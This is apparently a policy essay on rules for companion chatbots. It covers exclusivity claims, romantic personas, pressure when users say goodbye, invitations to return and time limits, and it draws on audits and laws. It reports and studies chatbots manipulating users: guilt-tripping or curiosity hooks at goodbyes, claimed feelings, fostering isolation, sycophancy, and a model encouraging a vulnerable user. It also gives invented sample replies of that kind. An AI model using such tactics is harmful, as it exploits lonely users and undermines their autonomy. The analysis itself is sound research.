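The different baselines don't explain the gap. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described the original GPT-5 as an improvement in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. If that is right, comparing the update with the older GPT-4o should have made the gain look larger. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to track its progress, while the clinicians used their own judgment. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, so no model could have satisfied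 all of them.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These numbers are uncertain because a detector sensitive enough to find most of the rare cases will also flag many harmless ones. The estimates also include only attachment that shows up in what people type.

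OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe reported that later models, up to GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied with the Model Spec as a whole 84–87% of the time. But their suite has only 596 prompts for 225 separate points, or fewer than three per point on average, so the results provide little evidence about exclusivity claims.

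### One draft rule and six replies

Suppose an operator adopts this rule for all users: *The chatbot must not claim to be the user's only, best or irreplaceable source of understanding or support, and must not discourage the user from seeing or confiding in other people.* A judge that applied this rule literally would get several of these invented replies wrong.

| Reply | Literal result | Better result |
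|---|---|---|
| "Nobody will ever get you the way I do." | Banned | Banned |
| "I am available at 3 a.m." | Allowed | Allowed |
| In a story that Maya is writing with the chatbot, it voices a jealous duke who tells her character, "Only I understand you." | Banned | Allowed |
| Maya writes, "You are all I have," and the chatbot replies, "I know. And I've got you." | Allowed | Banned |
| Maya describes a boyfriend who hits her. The chatbot urges her to stay away from him and to ring Priya. | Banned | Allowed |
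| "I love that you always come to me first." | Allowed | Depends on the history |

A chatbot can truthfully say that it is available at 3 a.m., and someone who can't sleep may be glad of that. It would be a problem if the chatbot then compared itself with someone in the user's life by adding, "which is more than Priya can say". OpenAI's examples show why a list of banned phrases would not work. In a reply that OpenAI presents as good, ChatGPT offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud". The Model Spec includes "I'm always here for you" in a bad reply to a lonely user. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but in the bad reply the assistant also tells the user how special they are and says it wishes it could hold them. Those added declarations seem to make the reply a violation.

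The rule goes too far when it blocks the jealous duke, since novels are full of possessive men and Maya may want to write one. But if all fiction were exempt, the rule would cover almost nothing on a companion app, because Leo is a fictional character too, and so were the *Game of Thrones* characters that Sewell Setzer talked to. The exemption should depend on whether Maya is playing someone else or herself. If the duke starts complaining about Priya, a real person, the story has become a cover for the behaviour the rule should prevent.

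"You are all I have" is the hardest of the six. Maya makes the exclusivity claim herself, so the chatbot can confirm it without making the claim itself, and the draft rule is too narrow to stop this. Flatly contradicting her would be no better, because she may be right and would be insulted to hear otherwise from software. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post adds that a chatbot may be the only relationship from which someone with no others can start to build more. A better reply would take her loneliness seriously and ask whether there was someone she used to talk to. In OpenAI's published example, a user says that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Asking this matters because doing so treats the preference as worth understanding.

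A more dangerous fault is that a ban on discouraging contact with other people would block advice that could keep Maya safe from her violent boyfriend. One way to tell protective advice from isolating advice is to check whether it directs her to other sources of support, such as Priya, a relative or a helpline. "Forget him, you have me" leaves her with only the chatbot. The chatbot should show more restraint with ordinary relationship troubles. When a user who has lost interest in a boyfriend asks whether to break up, OpenAI's example of a good reply leaves the decision to the user.

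"I love that you always come to me first" would be unremarkable once, but if the chatbot says it on sixty evenings, Maya learns to see turning to Priya first as a small betrayal.

A revised rule might read: *The chatbot must not claim or agree that it is the user's only, best or irreplaceable source of understanding or support, and must not discourage contact with other people in favour of itself. In fiction, this applies when users play themselves or when a character refers to real people in their lives.* This version handles five of the six replies correctly, but it makes judging harder because the judge must now work out who is real. The sixth reply still needs a check across many conversations.

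### Why a well-written rule can fail in use

An operator can write a persona that leads a model to break the rule without telling it to. Suppose a system prompt describes Leo, the companion, as devoted, possessive and easily hurt when Maya, the user, goes out. The prompt doesn't order exclusivity claims, but a model that plays the part well will make them. OpenAI's rule takes precedence because a root rule outranks an operator's instructions, but the persona influences every reply, and the model has to recognise the conflict each time.

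The published rules also have limited reach. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as covering the model, not the whole product around it. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Neither document binds an operator that builds on another company's open model. Such an operator can retrain the model, or steer it as the researchers in the British trial steered Llama.

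Long conversations cause a different problem. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after Leo has been tender and possessive for an hour, he is most likely to continue that way. OpenAI says its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them, but those tests were about self-harm and suicide. Its later work on noticing risk that builds up across messages also covers only self-harm and harm to others so far, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*. Guo and Wolfe tested short conversations and list longer ones as future work.

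*Coherence, Not Conformity*, an essay critical of Anthropic, describes such drift second-hand, drawing on an Anthropic paper in which models slid away from their usual character, sometimes with emotionally vulnerable users. In some cases, a model presented itself as the user's only companion as the user became more isolated. One user went from saying "I love you" to wanting to leave the world behind in four turns, and the model encouraged it. The essayist accepts that these harms are real but worries that developers will treat every deep relationship with an AI as drift and correct it. That worry has some basis, because people also disclose their emotions in conversations that do them good.

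User ratings can undermine the rule during training because they tend to reward sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. Users can also resist a correction. According to Mowshowitz, who considers GPT-4o the biggest source of these problems, people protested so strongly when OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 that the company reversed course.

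OpenAI has committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Ratings are harder to avoid optimising for, because they are one of the main ways a developer learns what benefits users. A lonely person who prefers "I know. And I've got you" to a question about old friends is rating both replies honestly, so the developer can't discard that rating as noise and has to decide in advance that the rule outweighs it.

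## Limits on romantic and intimate framing

When Leo tells Maya "I love you. You know that, right?", he doesn't compare himself with Priya or anyone else, so a rule against exclusivity claims would allow the message. Anyone who wants to block it has to decide how much of the relationship itself to forbid.

The narrowest limit covers only sexual content. A broader one also rules out nonsexual romance, such as a boyfriend persona that only kisses the user goodnight. Others forbid the chatbot to play a relative, claim feelings or call itself a friend. The broadest text is Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a template the US consumer group wrote for state legislators.

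| Limit | Invented reply that it would stop | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual content | A sexually explicit scene | California's law; the UK's plan of June 2026 |
| No romantic role-play | "Goodnight, my love. Dream of us." | Washington's and Oregon's laws, from January 2027 |
| No partner or relative | "Come and tell your big brother about it." | China's rules, since July 2026 |
| No claimed feelings | "I missed you today." | Public Citizen's model law |
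| No friend | "That's what friends like me are for." | Public Citizen's model law |

All of these limits protect only minors. One limit doesn't necessarily cover what another does, since a chatbot can claim feelings without playing a particular character, or play a virtual brother without claiming feelings.

### Public Citizen's three features

The model law would stop companies from offering minors three "restricted human-like AI features".

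- *Feeling simulation* is when a chatbot represents itself as having "humanity, sentience, emotions, or desires".
- *Relationship simulation* is when it simulates an emotional attachment or personal relationship with the user. The examples are a friend, a romantic partner, a therapist and a "primary source of emotional support", the last of which overlaps with an exclusivity claim.
- *Companionship nudging* is when it reminds or prompts the user to return for emotional support or company.

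Separating the three helps because each can occur alone. Leo could say he was lonely without naming any relationship, and a notification reading "Time for your evening chat?" nudges the user without claiming a feeling.

The drawback is that the text applies to every generative AI chatbot, not only companions, and makes no exception for figures of speech. Under a literal reading, "I'd love to help with your essay" represents the chatbot as having a desire. Companies would have to "ensure" that minors never encounter these features, so a cautious company might remove a good deal of harmless friendliness.

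The law would also affect adults. A company could offer a version without the three features to minors and "non-verified users", so an adult who refused to prove their age would get the same version as minors.

Public Citizen warns lawmakers against imposing these limits overnight, because it has seen abrupt updates trigger mental health crises in people who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. It recommends a transition period in which companies phase out use by existing child users and admit no new ones.

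### Partners, relatives and romantic bonds

China's Interim Measures, in force since July 15, 2026, prohibit virtual partners and virtual family members for anyone under 18, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. The ban doesn't name friends, so a 15-year-old can apparently still have a virtual friend, in a "minor mode" that limits usage time and lets parents block specific characters.

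Including virtual relatives in these limits makes sense if the worry is dependence. A child could become as dependent on a virtual mother as on a virtual boyfriend, and a filter for sexual content would not block the virtual mother.

Inspectors can easily check a ban on named relationships by reading the persona's description, but operators can just as easily evade it by renaming a "boyfriend" a "best friend" without changing what he says. China partly closes this gap with rules on conduct that protect users of all ages. Operators must not induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design services to replace real social interaction. But the Measures exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as work assistants and question-answering tools, and it is unclear whether they would apply if a teenager started confiding in one.

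The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. One of the eight listed techniques is "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds". This wording fits a girlfriend persona, but "building romantic bonds" could also cover a chatbot with no romantic label that becomes more affectionate over several weeks. A separate clause covers sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue, so a chatbot's romance with a minor can break the law without being sexual.

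Friendship is not on Washington's list, but the word "including" introduces it, so a regulator could argue that some friend personas count too.

The Washington duty applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon's law also covers operators who have reason to believe a user is a minor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Oregon's law targets false claims of sentience and simulated emotional dependence as well as romantic or sexual innuendo. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), so no court has interpreted either one.

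### Britain's "intimate functionality"

On June 15, 2026, the UK government announced a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and said it would restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots, according to Inside Global Tech's *Online Safety in the UK* (2026). It did not define the latter phrase, and its descriptions of the plan differ. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, referring to chatbots that primarily offer "sexual or romantic role-play". The detailed plan, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), covers only services whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Other chatbots would have to ask for proof of age only for features that enable sexually explicit interaction. A nonsexual boyfriend persona would therefore fall under Kendall's wording but probably not under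 the plan's.

There are good reasons to keep sexual content away from children, whatever its effect on dependence. DSIT, the government's technology department, cites evidence of chatbots behaving like groomers, on general-purpose services as well as romantic apps. In an account from the helpline Childline, a 13-year-old girl found sexual role-play with an AI character "more real" than the more explicit material she had seen online. Internal Meta documents had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI intimacy is turning abusive. Congress must act*.

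A rule that covers only sexual content can miss dependence, because people can become dependent on a chatbot without such content. Nothing Leo wrote to Maya was explicit. In the British trial described earlier, people became attached to a chatbot while discussing their feelings or politics.

McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that Britain is regulating romantic uses of AI companions when teenagers mostly want a confidant. In a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions, McStay and a colleague found that only about 5% used them for romance or sex, while just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI. Two-thirds reported no effect on their friendships, but 7% were withdrawing into their AI relationships. A ban on sexual role-play would do little to help those among the 7% whose relationship with the AI is a friendship.

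Young people advising researchers at Oxford had similar priorities. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues describe sessions with an advisory group aged 16 to 24. The group thought AI romance could be harmful but was unlikely among their peers. They rated over-reliance on AI for emotional support as both likely and serious. They also dismissed the idea that young people become attached to AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with the Reddit posts in which teenagers grieve for characters. The group may not have included the kind of people who write those posts.

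Reinecke and colleagues also question the age limit. A 17-year-old in the UK can legally have sex but, under the plan, could not role-play romance with a chatbot. They suspect the government is treating AI romance like pornography and ask it to explain why. They would prefer limits on human-like and engagement-maximising design for under-16s, whether or not a product offers romance.

McStay proposes defining "intimate functionality" using a technical standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026, from a working group McStay chaired. The standard distinguishes "weak" empathy, which means detecting and responding to someone's emotions, from the "strong" human kind, which adds feeling and responsibility. An intimate functionality would then be anything built to look as though it has strong empathy when it has only weak empathy. This definition describes the problem well, but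 it is too broad for a ban because, as McStay says, it covers every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm. It works better as a basis for the standard's milder remedies, such as explaining the limits of the chatbot's empathy at sign-up.

DSIT's *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026), published in July, reports that 80% of respondents to the full consultation survey saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered a separate survey for young people. The government decided to require breaks for under-18s but did not ban friend personas. It said that a human-like persona can be useful in supervised settings, such as when a child is practising a foreign language. It has not yet published the regulations that will define which chatbots the measures cover.

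### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than any of these limits. In November 2025 it began removing open-ended chat for American users under 18, and later did the same in other countries, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. The company no longer had to judge whether each reply to a teenager was too romantic, but teenagers also lost harmless uses, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation or working through a story with a character.

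Little is known about what those teenagers did next. They may have turned to friends, to another app or to nobody. The company went bankrupt eleven months later, but it was also facing several lawsuits, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that the change was a commercial mistake.

The change did not affect the personas that adults talk to. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on several services whether they were human. Phillips recounts in *The Ticker Tape* that one Character.AI persona said yes and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to feel pain and joy. A chatbot on Nomi, another companion app, claimed to have emotions "just like everyone else", while the chatbot Pi said plainly that it was an AI. These conversations are too few to show how common such claims are, but they show that adults can still easily come across them.

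OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but restricted its content. ChatGPT for Teens, introduced on August 19, 2026 (Koh, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, 2026), is for users aged 13 to 17 and has stronger protections around romantic and sexual chats (Slashdot, *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, 2026). ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that in October a watchdog group found that some of the product's safeguards did not work as intended and called it an "unacceptable risk" to children. Limits on romance also do not address the other behavior reported by Maxwell in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (2026), that the chatbot still acted like an always-available friend and encouraged teenagers to keep chatting.

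### The dispute over adults

None of the legal limits above forbids an adult from having a virtual partner. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, the company itself made the change. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) presents much of the case for and against protecting adults too.

The case against restricting adults' intimacy with chatbots starts with autonomy, since choosing whom or what to be close to is a large part of running one's own life. Most documented conversations with companions have been harmless. People grow attached even to things that make no effort to win them over; soldiers, for example, have held funerals for bomb-disposal robots. Because chatbots use human language, developers could not remove everything human-like about them. Adults cry over characters in novels, and no one accuses the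 novelist of deceiving them. De Freitas and colleagues also found that warmth can comfort people.

The argument from warmth is the weakest of these, because the longer trials found little lasting benefit. The comparison with fiction is limited. Teo and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Henry Shevlin between "ironic" anthropomorphism, in which people know that a character is make-believe, and the "unironic" kind that conversational AI is designed to bring out. A chatbot can also change what it says because the user seems lonely, which a character in a novel can't do.

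Autonomy is a better argument, since adults are entitled to choose things that do them no good, but many users never chose to form an emotional connection with a chatbot. Teo and colleagues cite an MIT study in which people who weren't looking for companionship formed these connections over time.

The opposing argument is that companions deceive people and give companies too much power over them. Telling users that a chatbot is software doesn't solve this, because people can know it and still experience the connection as real. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, complains that companions "express needs and desires", which users may feel obliged to meet. The company can also change the persona or raise the price, and the user's only option is to leave, which attachment makes hard. It can even make affection a reward for use. The Washington Examiner piece quotes a report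 that users of one chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI unlocked racier content as they progressed through "levels" of conversation.

JCOTS found documented emotional and relational harms among adults as well as minors, generally in people who had turned to chatbots for intimacy, romance or mental health support. However, these harms are only correlated with chatbot use, and cases that become known because something went wrong can't show how risky a virtual partner is for most people.

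The best reply to the argument about power is that it is an objection to what companies do with virtual partners. A law could stop a company from charging for each level of affection, or from making a persona sulk when the user goes out, while still allowing adults to use the persona. Teo and colleagues similarly think the law should address which kinds of human-likeness to allow, and how much. They suggest, for example, that a companion may not need to sigh or invent a life story to connect with someone.

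That approach seems right for adults on the present evidence. Someone who asks for a virtual partner and gets one has not been tricked, but a chatbot that tells them "it hurts me when you see Priya" is pressuring them with a false statement.

### Three hard cases

If a 16-year-old writing a novel with a chatbot asks for a scene in which two characters fall in love, Washington's clause should allow the scene because the chatbot isn't courting the user. Public Citizen's text should too, because its definitions concern how the chatbot presents itself and its relationship with the user. The outcome under Oregon's rule on romantic innuendo is harder to predict.

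The answer changes if the teenager plays the heroine and the same duke courts her every night for three months. One way to tell whether the duke is a partner persona or only a character is to see how the chatbot responds when she steps out of the story to say she has homework. If it stays affectionate in the duke's voice and acts unhappy that she is leaving, the duke is a partner persona. An operator could have the chatbot drop the character's voice whenever users write as themselves.

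Washington's law may be too strict about fiction in another way. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age, with no exception for characters. An adult who asks a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde whether it is human presumably knows the answer, but the chatbot would have to break character to give it.

The second case is a widowed 50-year-old who asks a companion app for a partner who will say "I love you". The operator could agree but rule out jealousy, guilt and affection that has to be paid for. Making the partner less intense as well might not be safer, because moderate warmth made people most attached in the British trial. The case would be different if the same person had opened a general assistant for help with a tax form and it started declaring its love weeks later. They never asked for a partner, so the argument from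 autonomy doesn't apply. A sensible rule for adults is that romance has to start with a clear request from the user.

In the last case, a 15-year-old whose friends have left them out of a party asks a general assistant for comfort. The UK's limit on sexual content doesn't apply, and Washington's law doesn't forbid comfort. Public Citizen's model would rule out "I'm your friend, and I hate seeing you hurt", which claims both a relationship and a feeling. It would still allow a reply that is warm about the teenager's feelings without claiming that the assistant has any, such as "Being left out by people you trusted is horrible. Do you want to tell me what happened?"

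Nobody has tested whether the second reply comforts people as well as the first. It might, if people are comforted mostly by feeling heard. A curt reply with a helpline number would be worse than either. Many of the young people in the Oxford group turned to AI because it felt less daunting than telling a parent, teacher or clinician, and a teenager who gets a cold answer from a chatbot may not go on to talk to a person.

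## Rules on goodbyes, invitations to return and time limits

A chatbot that plays a friend could also send the reply that kept Maya from going to bed, so a ban on romance would not stop it. Rules against exit pressure apply to the moment when a user tries to leave, so they are easier to check than rules about a pattern that builds up over weeks. Lawmakers have also written rules about chatbots that message users first and about how long a child can chat.

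### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The main evidence on chatbots pressuring users to stay when they try to leave comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 phrases such as "goodbye" and "ttyl" (talk to you later). At least one appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations both with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in the researchers' own week-long loneliness experiment. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the groups with the longest conversations, more than half contained one.

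The researchers then audited six popular apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". The model exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

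The audit's conversations were only four messages long. The most common tactic was a reply like "You're leaving already?", which a person might also say to someone who left that soon, so the rates could be lower after an hour of chat. But the audit does show that these chatbots can resist a goodbye even without a long relationship with the user.

It doesn't show that anyone designed them to do so. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, operators' instructions or something else. The rates also don't consistently match the apps' business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

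### What makes people stay

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of these exchanges, with the neutral goodbye reworded to be plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

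| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | n/a | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
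| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

In the audit, 3% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

The paper reports that manipulative goodbyes increased engagement "by up to 14×". That figure is accurate for messages sent after the curiosity reply, but it amounts to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. The comparison also somewhat favours the manipulative replies, because Jessie's neutral goodbye closed the conversation while the other five replies left it open. The researchers did not test a friendly reply that just asked a question, so part of the effect may come from people's ordinary habit of answering when spoken to.

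Their reading of 250 conversations that continued supports this. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they softened their replies, for example by being polite. After Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and estimated how much of the effect each emotion explained. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words, but not the extra time, which suggests that people told the chatbot off and then left. Some wrote things like "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment explained none of the effect.

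Guilt explained none of it either, but these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to need a closer bond, so their result is weak evidence about Maya, who has known Leo for four months. Curiosity doesn't need such a bond, since in another experiment, with 1,160 adults, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

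The needy and forceful replies made people want to quit the app. The curiosity reply didn't, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to remove the needy and forceful replies but keep the curiosity reply, which holds people in the chat longest. A rule would add most by covering the curiosity reply, since companies have less reason to remove it themselves.

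### The right to detach

Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, gives a reason to protect users' ability to leave a chat, regardless of how long a tactic keeps them there. In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* (Huntington, 2025), she argues that lawmakers can learn from how family law handles intimate relationships, including how it protects people from abuse by those close to them, particularly when one side has more power. Under her approach, as described in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, chatbot companies would have to disclose that the emotion is simulated, make it possible to disengage and prevent coercive intimacy. Regulators would ask whether users can detach and whether the design allows them to leave.

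The company holds this power. Huntington says people feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot when they are "actually in a relationship with a tech company".

A chatbot also has less justification than a human partner for asking someone to stay. A husband who says he will be lonely is usually telling the truth, and his wife may want to take that into account. Nobody has good evidence that Leo is lonely, and his operator may profit if Maya believes he is.

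A test of whether users can detach from a companion chatbot has to cover ending a conversation, talking less often and deleting the account. An app could make the first easy and the last very hard. For example, Leo might say a brief goodnight to Maya every evening but plead with her when she opens the account settings.

Huntington notes that regulations aimed at minors are more widely accepted than those aimed at adults, which may explain why lawmakers start with children. But that isn't evidence that adults can resist pressure to stay when they try to leave a chat, and the participants in the goodbye experiments were all adults.

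### What a rule on exit has to specify

A rule on exit needs to specify how a chatbot recognises that someone wants to leave and what it may then say. Washington's and China's rules differ on both points.

Washington's rule on goodbyes protects only minors. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative techniques, including "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user indicates a desire to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. Oregon's rule for minors is narrower. According to Morgan Lewis, it bars messages that simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation.

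Both clauses target the needy replies that people already dislike, but neither names the curiosity reply that kept people longest. "I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress, so the clauses may not cover it. A regulator in Washington could still argue that it is a manipulative technique for prolonging an emotional relationship, since the law's list of techniques is not exhaustive. Another clause covers statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", but the regulator might then have to show that somebody designed the reply for that purpose.

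China's rule protects users of all ages. Operators must offer convenient ways to leave, such as an on-screen button, a voice command or a typed keyword, according to Latham & Watkins. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing to interact. The rule doesn't depend on what emotion the chatbot expresses, so it would cover appeals to curiosity and pressure to respond as well as guilt. It is unclear whether the chatbot may still say goodnight, or whether "I have to be up early" counts as a request to leave.

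A list of keywords would miss that sentence. A language model can usually work out what it means, but will sometimes be wrong. Maya can keep typing if the chatbot wishes her a good night by mistake, but a missed goodbye may keep her up, so operators should treat doubtful cases as goodbyes. They also need to provide a visible exit button, because most of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues searched contained no recognisable goodbye.

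Rules on ending conversations need an exception for users who may be at risk of suicide. If someone who has been talking about suicide writes "Goodbye, and thank you for everything", they may mean that they intend to kill themselves. China's Measures require operators to intervene when a user's life is in danger, and Washington requires a protocol for responding to suicidal users.

Critics often complain that such laws are vague. The Reason Foundation asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features in its testimony on Washington's bill before it passed, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). Rules on goodbyes can meet that demand fairly well, because the two researchers who judged replies in the audit agreed almost perfectly, even though the apps and characters varied widely.

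An operator could adopt a rule like this for all users: *When a user shows they want to stop, the chatbot may reply once. The reply must not ask a question, hold back information or express hurt. If the user may be in danger, the crisis protocol applies instead.* The chatbot could still say "Before you go, the pharmacy closes at six", because that gives the user the information without making them stay to hear it.

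### Three replies to Maya

Suppose Maya writes that she is going to bed because she is seeing Priya in the morning.

A warm goodbye would be "Sleep well, and have fun with Priya." It acknowledges her plans and needs no answer.

Leo's reply, "Already? I had something to tell you. Fine, leave me here on my own", breaks the draft rule three times, with a question, a secret and a complaint. If Maya were 15, Washington's clause on simulated distress would cover the complaint. But an operator could delete the complaint and leave "Already? I had something to tell you." The evidence from Jessie suggests that this shorter version might keep Maya in the chat longer and annoy her less.

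The borderline reply is "Sleep well. I want to hear all about it tomorrow." It doesn't delay her tonight, and it is friendly about her day with Priya, but it also creates an expectation that she will talk to Leo tomorrow. If every evening ends this way, she may start to feel that skipping a day breaks a promise. The draft rule allows the reply, which seems right for an adult if it happens only now and then. For a 15-year-old, it comes close to another technique on Washington's list, prompting the user to return for companionship. "Have fun with Priya" is just as kind and doesn't prompt her to return.

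### Messages that invite the user back

A chatbot that accepts a goodbye can still send "I've been thinking about you" an hour later. Washington addresses such messages to minors in two clauses, one on reminding or prompting them to return for emotional support or companionship and the other on suggesting that they need to return frequently.

California's SB 1119, a child safety law for companion chatbots that applies from July 2027, similarly bans suggesting that a child needs to return often. It also requires operators to turn push notifications off by default for under-18s, and only a parent can turn them on, according to CalMatters' (2026) text of the law.

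The notification setting is much easier to check than a rule about wording, because an inspector doesn't have to decide what a message means. It would stop "How did your exam go?" as well as "I miss you". But it covers only push notifications, so it might not stop an email or a message that waits inside the app. A rule about wording can cover those, but it would lead to arguments over whether a question about an exam is an invitation to come back for companionship.

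Neither approach deals well with what Leo says when Maya returns of her own accord. When he says "Where were you? I was so lonely," she learns that staying away has bad consequences. Washington's clause on simulated distress covers only distress shown in response to a user's wish to leave, so it may not cover a complaint about an absence. California's ban on claiming to a child that the chatbot is capable of emotion would come closer to covering it.

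For adults, a reasonable rule would let a chatbot message first only when the user has asked for that kind of message, such as a reminder to take medicine at eight. Accepting notifications during setup shouldn't count as asking for messages in which the companion says it is lonely. Users should also be able to stop the messages without explaining why to the chatbot.

### Limits on minutes

Time limits restrict use regardless of how the chatbot behaves. SB 1119 limits children by default to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. A parent can change either limit, but the limits stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's. The limits can also apply to adults, because CalMatters' text lets operators either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. An operator that chooses the second option can lift the limits only for people it actually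 knows are adults.

In China, when a user of any age shows signs of excessive dependence, the operator must show how long the user has been chatting after every two consecutive hours, according to Latham & Watkins. China also requires a separate mode for minors that limits usage time. Oregon requires periodic reminders to take breaks, but only for minors. Many laws also require periodic notices that the chatbot isn't human, but these aren't meant to limit usage time.

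A time limit is clear, and software can enforce it without reading anyone's messages. It can also free up time lost to dependence. With a two-hour limit, a teenager who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night would have two more hours for sleep or homework.

However, people can become attached in far less time. In the British trial described earlier, a few minutes each weekday were enough, and California's limits would not have affected any of the participants. In the trial that blocked AI services for two weeks, daily minutes of use also did not predict well who gained most.

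Time spent is also a poor measure of what a chatbot displaces. A time limit could stop a teenager who spends two hours writing a story with a chatbot and then goes out with friends, but miss one who chats for forty minutes and thinks about it through every lesson.

The limits are also easy to get around. California's two-hour daily limit counts time across all the companion chatbots that one operator controls, but a child who reaches it can switch to another company's app. The law's definitions also don't say how long a break must be before a new session begins, so a five-minute break might be enough to start another one-hour session.

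Time limits are more useful for protecting sleep and schoolwork than for treating dependence. A parent or operator might do better to set a bedtime cutoff than to count daily minutes, since an hour of use after midnight is more likely to displace sleep than an hour at four in the afternoon.

A time limit also ends the conversation at a point the user didn't choose. If a 15-year-old is describing a bad day when the hour runs out, the operator has to avoid ending the session abruptly. A warning ten minutes earlier would help, and the crisis referral that California requires should remain available after the chat ends. A final message from the persona such as "They're making me go. Ask your mum to give us more time" would comply with the limit but encourage the child to argue against it.

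## Rules on memory and promises of permanence

Leo's last message to Maya, "I'll always be here. Nothing will ever change between us," makes a promise that depends on his operator, and no operator can keep it. Developers retire old models, and a new model given the same persona will write differently. An operator can also rewrite the persona, raise the price or go out of business. Character.AI's proposed buyer won't receive under-18s' accounts, so what teenagers built up in them will not move with the platform.

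A chatbot's design can suggest permanence even if the chatbot never promises to stay. One that remembers everything a user has told it, for example, seems lasting. So far, lawmakers have regulated chatbots' memory but mostly not their promises of permanence.

### Companions without an ending

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, treat endless relationships and sudden losses as separate faults. They drew their list of faults from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and they offer it as hypotheses for others to test.

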